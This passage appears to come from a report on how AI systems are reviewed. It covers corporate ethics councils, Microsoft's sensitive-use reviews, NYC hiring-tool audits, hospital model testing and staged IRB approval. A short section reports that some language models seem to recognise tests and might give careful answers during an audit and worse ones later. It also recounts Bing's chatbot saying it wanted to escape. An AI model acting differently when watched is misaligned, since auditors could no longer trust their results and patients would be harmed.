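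Google's AI ethics council lasted nine days, so it doesn't show how well outsiders review AI. Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) lists technology experts and digital ethicists among its members, so it didn't fail for lack of technical knowledge. Schuett and colleagues blame the appointments, and suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise would often choose better members. Much of the pressure came from Google's own staff, so executives weren't simply silencing their critics. But nothing in the council's design protected it once Google wanted to drop it.

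Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, had a more productive board. The board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members gave the board some credit for Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of all its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The board appears to have caught risks in both cases, but the evidence comes from the members themselves, and Axon may have had other reasons for these decisions.

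In spring 2022 the board considered a plan to test a drone armed with a Taser. Police would have used it only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted eight to four against the test but knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also specified the controls a responsible test would need. Its members had begun writing a public report on the proposal.

On June 2, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and connect them to cameras that AI would constantly monitor. For years the board had warned Axon against real-time, persistent surveillance. Members pleaded with the company to hold back, but it announced the plan without the consultation it had promised.

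The nine board members resigned on June 6, and Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Chief executive Rick Smith defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety (MPR News, 2022, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). He has a point, because parents and teachers have a stake in armed drones in schools and the ethics board didn't represent all of them. But Axon could have consulted the board first and held the public debate a few weeks later.

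The resignations achieved what the board's advice had not. But members can resign only once, and those who did could no longer see what Axon planned next. Later that year, the company set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

The number of members who stayed on is unclear. Schuett and colleagues count 11 members before the resignations, but a vote of eight to four requires at least 12.

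### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft relies mainly on its own employees for review. A product team must report an AI system to the company's Office of Responsible AI if the system's foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing with the OECD, confirms that staff must notify the office of these uses, which the company calls "sensitive uses". A tumour detector would probably qualify on the first two grounds.

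Microsoft's reviewers have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, data science, product management, user research, social science, public policy, international relations and law, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). A panel of other employees with expertise in areas such as human rights and privacy advises on difficult cases. Few hospital boards could assemble a group like this, but all of its members depend on Microsoft for their jobs.

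Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 450 sensitive-use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or almost nine a week. The team has handled over 1,900 since 2019, roughly a quarter of them in the latest year. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those, or roughly 28 projects, were in healthcare and life sciences. A separate review of generative AI covered nearly 2,500 products and features before release.

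Microsoft uses a questionnaire to sort this volume of work. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software assigns the project requirements based on the answers. Factual questions are a good choice because a team has less room to interpret "Does this system process health records?" (an invented example) than the Canadian form's question about whether the stakes are very high. The answers still come from the team, however, and Microsoft has added quality checks to make sure projects get suitable requirements.

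#### What the reviews changed

A few published cases show what happens after a team completes the form. One concerned Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Reviewers helped the product team identify the risk that the draft would include findings the radiologist hadn't made. The team then had practicing radiologists help evaluate each release. It tracked specific errors, such as omitting an abnormality's location in the body.

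The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must review and sign off on a draft before it can enter a patient's record. Committees that work only from a form seldom achieve product changes like these. A tired radiologist could still sign whatever the software has written.

Another case involved the voice version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The reviewers arranged for internal and external teams to attack the system before release, then helped design tests of specific risks, including imitation of a real person's voice. In response, the product team added a mechanism that blocks speech too different from the voices the product offers.

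Microsoft's ordinary release process, which is separate from sensitive-use review, included tests of Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech. The model guessed sensitive characteristics from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, most often personality and country or region of origin. An instruction not to make such guesses cut the rate to 0.4%. Microsoft released the Phi models openly, so other developers can run one without that instruction.

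In each case, reviewers had test results and could ask for more, which suggests that much of the value came from testing and not from the questions on the form. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish and had little reason to pick one in which reviewers missed something. The 450 cases show that teams use the process, but not how often it makes a product safer.

#### Who sits on the council

Microsoft's Responsible AI Council meets quarterly to oversee the whole program. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales.

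The council is therefore partly technical, and it leaves detailed product reviews to specialists. Vice presidents can make a product team obey, which Axon's board could not do, but they also run the divisions that profit when products launch on time. Separately, the responsible AI leaders regularly brief the environmental, social and public policy committee of Microsoft's board of directors.

Google DeepMind has also staffed its review council, the Institutional Review Committee, with employees. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, the committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and had played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Its members seemed to do this work alongside their main jobs.

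### The test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. According to Microsoft, they used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

The design looked strong because the trigger was fixed in advance and the board could draw on two companies with direct knowledge of the technology. But in 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The fullest account is a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes it, adding that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that the users didn't know about it.

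*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives a similar account. It also says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the Indian test. He told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

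If this account is right, the directors depended on an executive's word much as an ethics committee depends on a developer's form. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a council have a direct line to the board of directors. If the safety board had sent its decisions to OpenAI's directors in writing, the directors could have seen that two enhancements lacked approval.

In February 2023, Bing's new chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Users in India appear to have encountered the chatbot's bad behavior months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). Nobody can know what a proper review would have found. The board might have missed the problem before the test, but it could have required Microsoft to report complaints from India before a wider launch.

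### Meta's automated questionnaire

Meta's recent changes are the closest corporate equivalent to review by questionnaire. For years, human reviewers assessed nearly all of Meta's new features and updates for privacy and other risks, and teams needed approval before release. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) describes internal documents, first obtained by NPR, about a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The documents covered sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and the spread of falsehoods.

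Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and an AI system returns an "instant decision", according to heise online's *Internal documents*. The decision identifies areas of risk and lists what the team must do before launch. The team itself then confirms that it has done so. The European Union, which has stricter laws, is an exception.

Developers therefore report on the product at the start and on the safeguards at the end. If they leave a risk out of their first answers, the AI system may not require them to address it, and their final confirmation will still be truthful.

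Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details. Its spokesperson said that technology would add consistency to low-risk decisions, while people would still assess novel or complex issues. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta from 2020 to 2022, agreed that Meta could streamline some of the work but warned that pushing this too far would make reviews worse.

Krieger's old team illustrates how easily a company can end an internal body. Meta axed it in September 2022, as Taylor (2022) reported.

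#### Developments since the plan

In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk organization. According to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), AI would now review "low-risk" updates and people would audit the results later, but people would still review products with high or novel risks.

Meta's own description is more favorable. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours gathering information for standard forms. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, compares products with laws and policies, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. In most cases, AI does a first pass and experts check its work. Protti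 considers the results clearly better but gives no error rates.

The new system could be better than an ordinary questionnaire because software that reads a product's code isn't limited to what the developer chose to write. It might find that a feature collects users' locations when the team forgot to mention it. It can also read every page of every proposal, which no human team could do at this scale. But if the software fills in the form from the team's description, it will miss whatever the description omits.

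How the system decides that a product is low-risk also matters a great deal, because this determines whether a person examines it before launch. As an invented example, suppose Meta conducts 20,000 reviews a year, the system handles 18,000 of them alone, and 1% of those (180) are dangerous products that it has wrongly classed as low-risk. If auditors later check a random 5% of the automated decisions, they will look at 900 and can expect to find about nine mistakes. From these, they could estimate that the error rate is between 0.5% and 1.9% and conclude that the system needs fixing. The other 171 products would stay on the market unless someone complained. Meta could do better by checking more of the products used by children, where a mistake matters most.

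#### The chatbot rules

Human review at Meta has had serious failures too. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company's internal rules for its AI chatbots had permitted romantic talk with minors. Staff including Meta's chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

This case is unusual because the risk was written in ordinary language in a document the reviewers had approved. A parent with no technical training would have objected at once. It isn't publicly known whether the reviewers failed to read the passages closely or read them and accepted them. A shorter document or more time might have helped if they didn't read closely, but if they accepted the passages, Meta needed reviewers who were willing to refuse.

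### Expertise, independence and power

More engineers wouldn't have saved Google's council or made Axon consult its board. They probably wouldn't have prevented the test in India either, because Microsoft reportedly went ahead without the safety board's clearance. Technical knowledge was irrelevant in the chatbot case.

A company's review council needs enough independence to object to a project and enough power for its objections to affect what the company does. Axon's board was independent enough to oppose the company in public, but it had no power to stop a project. Microsoft's reviewers can impose requirements on a product team, but they work for the company that wants to sell the product.

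These cases also understate how often a lack of expertise is the problem. Somebody usually knows when a company overrules or bypasses a council, and may resign or talk to a journalist, but a council that approves a faulty product because nobody understood the test results doesn't know that anything went wrong. The faulty code behind the English police tool for predicting violence came to light because the developer reported it.

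One way to diagnose a council's failure is to imagine the same council with one thing changed. If it would have failed even with perfect knowledge, it lacked independence or power, whereas a council that would have failed even with a veto lacked information or the skill to use it. By this test, Axon's board needed power and the police committee needed someone to check the code. Appointing more machine learning experts would therefore fix only some failures.

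### The case for internal councils

Despite their weaknesses, internal councils have advantages that outsiders can't easily match, most obviously speed. If a board with Axon's two meetings a year had to handle Microsoft's 450 sensitive-use cases, it would face 225 at each meeting, or about two minutes per case in an eight-hour day. Full-time staff can also answer a question the same week, so engineers have less reason to avoid asking.

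Internal reviewers also have better access. They can ask to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones, talk to the engineer who ran them, and try the product before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Outside evaluators can do some of this, but usually only if the company agrees.

Internal reviewers can also influence a product while it is still easy to change. A council that meets only to approve finished products has far less chance to do this. For example, it is much easier to keep a radiology feature switched off by default before launch than to take it away from doctors who have got used to it. In 2025 Microsoft started a program to give teams early guidance on new capabilities, such as AI agents that operate a computer, before the company had formal policies for them.

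Federal research rules usually don't apply to commercial AI, so without an internal council, much of it would probably get no ethics review at all. A council that catches some risks is better than nothing, unless it makes other teams less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that this could happen if those teams rely on the council to assess risks for them.

A company could make its council more credible without giving outsiders control by having it report directly to the board of directors, protecting its members from dismissal over their decisions, and publishing the outcomes of its reviews. Microsoft has said it declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update. If companies published the number of projects their councils refused, the number they changed, and the number that managers approved over an objection, outsiders could begin to judge whether the reviews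 make a difference.

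## Audits and independent testing as a check on self-reports

Microsoft's reviewers can ask a product team for test results, but a hospital committee often has only the developer's description of them. An outside auditor can supply the missing evidence, so the committee doesn't have to rely entirely on what the developer knew and chose to write. The auditor's findings still depend on how much access the developer gives.

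### What different audits can find

In the simplest audit, the auditor checks only paperwork, comparing the form with the study plan, the test reports and any outside records. This can expose contradictions and false claims, such as the invented FDA clearance that Coast IRB accepted without looking it up. But if the developer's software miscalculated the accuracy, the same wrong figure may appear in every document.

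In a black-box test, the auditor examines the system from the outside by giving it cases with known answers and comparing its outputs with those answers. This can reveal that a tumour detector is poor at reading older women's scans even if the developer never checked, and it doesn't require the developer to hand over trade secrets. The Michigan researchers who found the sepsis model's weaknesses worked from its scores and the hospital's own records. However, a black-box test covers only the cases that someone thought to include, and it often can't explain a failure.

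*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for giving auditors two kinds of access beyond querying a model and seeing its outputs. With "white-box" access, auditors can examine the model's internal workings, attack it more effectively and retrain it to see how its behavior changes. With "outside-the-box" access, they get the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

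The code and data will often be more useful to a hospital than the model's internals. With the data, an auditor can check whether scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, an overlap that would make the system look more accurate than it is. An auditor might also have found the error that inflated the figures for the English police's violence tool by reading its code.

| What the auditor can examine | What an audit can reveal | What it can still miss |
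|---|---|---|
| Documents | Contradictions, missing tests, false claims | A wrong figure that every document repeats |
| Inputs and outputs | Accuracy by group, failure at a new hospital | Causes of failure, cases nobody tried |
| Code, data and internals | Coding errors, overlap between training and test data | How staff will use the system |

The same paper concludes that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. The phrase "independently audited" is not enough, because it could describe any row of the table.

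### How an average hides a group

Suppose a developer reports that a system is 90% accurate on 1,000 patients, a tenth of whom are 75 or older. An auditor tests the system on those 100 older patients and finds that it is right for 70 of them. The developer's average implies 900 correct answers in total, so the system must have been right for 830 of the 900 younger patients, or about 92%:

0.90 = (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.90 × *x*), so *x* = 0.83 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.922

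If the average is right, the auditor has learned the error rates for both groups by testing only one. The system is wrong for 30% of older patients and about 8% of younger ones, so an older patient is almost four times as likely to get a wrong answer.

An overall accuracy figure can almost completely hide errors in a smaller group. If a system were wrong about every patient in a group that made up 1% of the total, it could still be 90% accurate overall by being right about 90.9% of everyone else.

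### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The enforcing agency's rule (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) also requires employers to publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

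The required audit is narrow. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects or scores above the median. The auditor then divides that share by the highest group's share to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no duty to act when an audit finds a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees.

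#### Employers decide whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%), and 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the researchers added some they already knew had published audits, so the share of all employers that publish audits may be lower than 5%.

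The study didn't establish how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software, and one could avoid the audit by saying that the score was one factor among several, which nobody outside the company can easily check. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

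Employers have a financial reason to read the law this way. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. According to the study, the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

*Null Compliance* also draws on auditor interviews from *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and some thought that many, if not most, hiring tools had ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. The most likely explanation is that employers mostly publish favorable results, although the study couldn't prove this.

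An ethics committee creates the same loophole when its form asks whether a project uses AI and gives the extra questions only to applicants who answer "yes". The committee could instead ask what the software does and decide for itself which questions apply.

#### What the published audits left out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all the audits they could find up to November 2024, which were 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that few individual ratios were that low, because one audit contains many ratios and the later sample was larger.

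A more serious problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, women would have advanced at a higher rate than men, with 90 of 150 advancing, and the ratio for men would be 0.83.

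Gerchick and colleagues used this sort of calculation and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That figure fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. The second assumption is more realistic, but it still leaves many reassuring results in doubt.

Some audits also used data with little connection to the employer. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, and in one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The law lets employers pool their records, so a company can publish an audit that uses few or no records from its own applicants. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it relied on a test done at another hospital with different patients.

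Pooling different jobs can hide discrimination too. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for engineering jobs, and the reverse for clerical jobs. Pooled, each group has 80 of 200 applicants advanced, so the ratio of their selection rates is a perfect 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

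#### Enforcement

The city rarely caught these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, of enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials hadn't followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

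An audit does little good if the lay committee that receives it can't judge its quality and doesn't consult someone who can.

The city also relied on complaints, but its telephone hotline misdirected 75% of the comptroller's test calls. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They add that the city fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to pursue all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

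Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that decisions made by algorithms are one of its priorities.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law that borrows from New York's but requires employers to notify people about automated tools rather than audit the tools. It takes effect in October 2027. Courts may consider evidence of bias testing when they hear discrimination claims, which gives employers some reason to test anyway.

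New York's experience is better evidence against weak audit rules than against audits. Employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, and those that complied could publish results based on other companies' applicants. A hospital committee that controls approval can close both loopholes by requiring a test on the hospital's own patients before approving a system.

### How many hospitals test their models

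University of Minnesota researchers analyzed a 2023 national survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

ONC has published figures from the 2024 survey, in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI. The share that tests models depends on how many models a hospital has to test in order to count:

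| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models | 82% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models | 71% | 57% |

The stricter measure was 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023, and it rose substantially within a year. The Minnesota figures probably use that measure too, since they are close to ONC's for the same year. But the 82% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a patient's safety depends on whether the hospital tested the model used in that patient's care. Another 21% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for bias.

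Differences between hospitals are large. These figures for 2024 appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |

Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI, at 37% compared with 86% of hospitals in a system. Their patients therefore encounter fewer of these models, but the ones they do encounter are less likely to have been tested locally. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models tested more often in 2023. A hospital that can build a model usually has staff who can test one, but a small hospital that buys a finished product may not.

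The survey is also a self-report. It usually went to the hospital's chief information officer, and nobody checked the answers against test results. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to make them more representative, but weighting can't correct for a hospital that counts a quick look at the vendor's figures as a test.

### What limits an audit

#### Payment and independence

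Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or in the result, but may still hope to be hired again next year. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, but they never saw a published audit in which a tool had failed. Employers may have kept failed audits private, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient.

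*Null Compliance* cites research on pollution monitoring in which both regulated companies and outside auditors produced false data. A committee could reduce an auditor's temptation to falsify data by choosing the auditor itself and having the developer pay through the hospital.

#### Standards and access

New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

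Auditors disagreed even about how to do a simple calculation. An impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one, so it cannot correctly exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had often differed over which groups could serve as the basis for comparison.

Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how the software works. A hospital using a commercial product has the same problem, though it can run the product on its own records if the contract allows.

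#### Cost and small groups

Much of the cost of testing a medical system comes from establishing the right answers. Suppose the system's true accuracy for patients aged 75 and over is 70%, and an auditor wants to measure it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor needs about 323 patients from that group. If a radiologist takes five minutes to check each scan, the work takes about 27 hours. If only one patient in ten is 75 or over, an auditor who picked patients at random would need about 3,230 of them, and checking their scans would take about 269 hours. Selecting older patients deliberately is therefore much cheaper.

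A small audit can easily give false reassurance. If it covered 200 random patients, only about 20 would be 75 or older. If the tool were correct for 14 of those 20, its true accuracy for that age group could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Local Law 144 avoids such imprecise estimates by letting auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but then the audit doesn't show how the tool treats those groups. In practice, auditors often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

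#### Models that recognise a test

Some language models show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. A chatbot that does so might give careful medical advice during an audit and worse advice to patients later. This isn't a concern for a simple tumour detector, which only turns a scan into a score. Auditors can make the test harder to recognise by using realistic patient messages instead of obvious exam questions, but they can't be certain this has worked. Good results from a short test of a chatbot are therefore weaker evidence than the same results from a tumour detector.

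Because of drift, a hospital also has to repeat its tests from time to time, whatever kind of system it uses.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act accepts self-assessment for many systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for hiring, grading students and deciding who gets public benefits. Before selling one, the developer has to establish that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the developer does this through "internal control", without an outside body.

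Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception on that list. A notified body, which is an organization authorized to check products, must assess them unless their developers have fully applied recognized technical standards.

Europe's existing medical device law generally requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including AI. An AI tumour detector would therefore normally need this assessment, but it may consist largely of reviewing documents, and it doesn't replace testing the detector on a particular hospital's patients.

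For hiring tools, New York's law is stricter than the EU's AI Act in requiring an outside auditor, although the Act's requirements cover far more than selection rates. The Act gives developers some of the discretion that weakened New York's law. A developer can conclude that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document its reasoning, so a regulator can at least examine it.

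None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so a university's ethics committee may be the only body that reviews such a system.

### What a lay committee can do with an audit

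A committee doesn't need to know how to conduct an audit in order to demand one. It can ask the auditor to put the main results on one page:

- who did the test, who paid for it and what access the auditor had
- which version of the system the auditor tested
- where and when the test patients received care
- how many patients in each group the auditor tested, and how many answers were right
- how many patients had no recorded age, sex or ethnicity
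- what the auditor could not test

For the invented system above, the central part of the page would look like this:

| Age group | Patients tested | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 900 | 830 | 92% |
| 75 and over | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Any member can see that something is wrong in the bottom row. For a rare condition, the table should also list missed cases and false alarms, because overall accuracy can hide them, as it did with the English police's offender tool. Members should also check whether a group is missing, whether any row is based on only a few patients, and whether the version tested is the one the hospital plans to use. If they don't understand the page, they can ask a consultant to explain it, which is a much smaller job than finding the flaws from a questionnaire.

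A hospital can't afford to audit every system. It could require audits of all systems that affect treatment and of a random sample of the rest. Developers of low-risk tools would then know that someone might check their answers, which would give them a reason to run the tests themselves.

A committee's demand for an audit is effective only if the committee will refuse a project without one. An IRB can refuse research, but a committee can refuse products bought for ordinary care only if the hospital gives it that power. A refusal is easiest to justify for a finished product. Insisting on results at an early stage would block the study meant to produce them.

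## Approval in stages, from silent testing to full use

A committee that reviews an AI project only once must do so either early, when the developer has few results to show, or late, when the design is hard to change. International guidelines require early review. Yet WHO observes that ethical problems in AI research often appear only after work has begun, for example when researchers find a new use for a large dataset or when bias appears late. Committees are supposed to deal with this through continuing review, in which they check a study again at regular intervals, but WHO finds that they often neglect it because they lack resources.

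Under staged approval, a developer gets permission for one step at a time and has to return with results to get permission for the next. The project waits until that permission is given, so a developer who wants to continue has a reason to bring the evidence. Continuing review relies on the committee to act, and if a busy committee neglects it, the study may carry on.

Staged approval doesn't give reviewers more time, though. WHO doubts that committees can always repeat a full review at a later stage. It suggests that they monitor projects continuously and share the work with bodies such as data access committees and regulators.

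### The three-stage framework

The most widely promoted version comes from Tamiko Eto, who has run IRB operations at the Mayo Clinic, and her coauthors. In an early white paper, *A Novel, Streamlined Approach to the IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence*, Eto, Lifson and Vidal (2025) argued that a hospital whose doctors build their own AI tools may become the tools' legal manufacturer, so its IRB should manage risks together with the rest of the institution. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) present the full framework in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*.

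Before development starts, researchers state what the system is for, whom it serves, where it will operate and which decisions it must not be used for. In one example, a tool highlights tumour boundaries for surgeons planning operations on adults, and it must not be used in emergencies or for children. A lay member can later check whether the project still matches this statement.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence due by the end | Usual review at the University of Washington |
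|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery | The team trains a model on existing data, and nobody acts on its output | A link between the data and the outcome, from suitable and representative data | Expedited |
| 2. Validation | People check the output, but it can't affect anyone's care | Results from diverse populations, a risk assessment, version control, tests with intended users | Expedited, with AI specialists |
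| 3. Real use within research | The output influences decisions | Performance reports by group, user training materials, plans for monitoring and incidents | Often the full board, with AI specialists |

A study's stage depends on how close the system is to affecting someone. If a student adviser reads an AI risk score and only comments on whether it seems reasonable, the study is in Stage 2, but if she changes a student's course because of the score, it is in Stage 3. The stage also limits what researchers can claim. After Stage 1, a team can report that its model found patterns in old cancer scans but not that it helps doctors diagnose patients.

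In Stage 3, the IRB checks that people can override the system, that participants know about it, and that there is a plan for switching it off. The team must also name in advance the results that would lead it to change, suspend or end the study. A project can go back a stage when the system changes.

The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from the MRCT Center, a clinical trials policy center at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, gives reviewers questions for each stage. One question for the middle stage is how the team will evaluate false positives and false negatives. The framework also suggests considering performance during discovery to decide whether development should continue. The University of Washington drew on both documents. Its IRB reviews one stage of an AI system's development at a time, and the team needs a new application or a formal modification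 for each further stage.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) calls the framework an "emerging gold standard". The agreement is not fully independent, because Eto and one of her coauthors sat on the MRCT Center's task force.

The framework specifies what kind of evidence a team must provide but sets few minimum standards for the results. A team could finish Stage 2 with a table showing 65% accuracy for one group, and the board would still have to decide whether that was good enough.

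Nobody appears to have measured whether the framework helps boards catch more risks or finish reviews sooner. Eto and colleagues report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, and quote grateful comments from people who attended presentations. Eto's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool*, a companion guide for reviewers, reports a 21% improvement in reviewer confidence. Eto and colleagues criticize the Veterans Affairs pilot for relying on reviewers' attitudes, but their own evidence has the same weakness. Institutions that use the framework could compare how many AI projects their boards changed or stopped before and after adopting it.

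### Silent trials

The most informative test in the middle stage is often a silent trial, in which staff don't see the system's output. Tests on old records use data that has usually been selected and cleaned, whereas a silent trial includes whichever patients arrive, scanned on the hospital's current machines.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier testing, and just before the silent trial a developer could have reported that figure on a questionnaire in good faith. In the silent trial, the AUC was only 0.50, no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

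This is one dramatic case, published by people who fixed their model. There is no good estimate of how often silent trials uncover such failures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review that includes silent evaluations, maps the studies instead of pooling their results because their methods varied so much.

Keeping a trial silent takes some care. WHO describes a project to identify bacteria and fungi from microscope images, using a database of 25,000 pictures. The researchers planned to validate the tool in clinical settings without basing any treatment or diagnosis on it. The ethics committee asked how they would ensure this. The question matters because a technician who has seen the tool identify a fungus may find it hard to ignore the result.

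A silent trial also can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output. WHO cites a randomized trial in which an algorithm predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but deaths and the length of hospital stays didn't change. A committee therefore needs results from a live stage before it approves full use.

### Duke's checkpoints

Eto and colleagues expect other governance bodies in the institution to take over from the IRB when the research ends, so a hospital that wants to control full use needs its own approval stages. Duke Health, in North Carolina, has a process called ABCDS Oversight for this purpose. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases with checkpoints during development and use. In the first phase, developers measure the model's performance on past cases and validate it internally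 and externally. The second phase is a silent evaluation on new cases.

Duke's process covers the whole life of an algorithm, including ordinary clinical use. But counts of the tools Duke has held back or withdrawn are hard to find. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether its checkpoints stop bad tools or let every tool through.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

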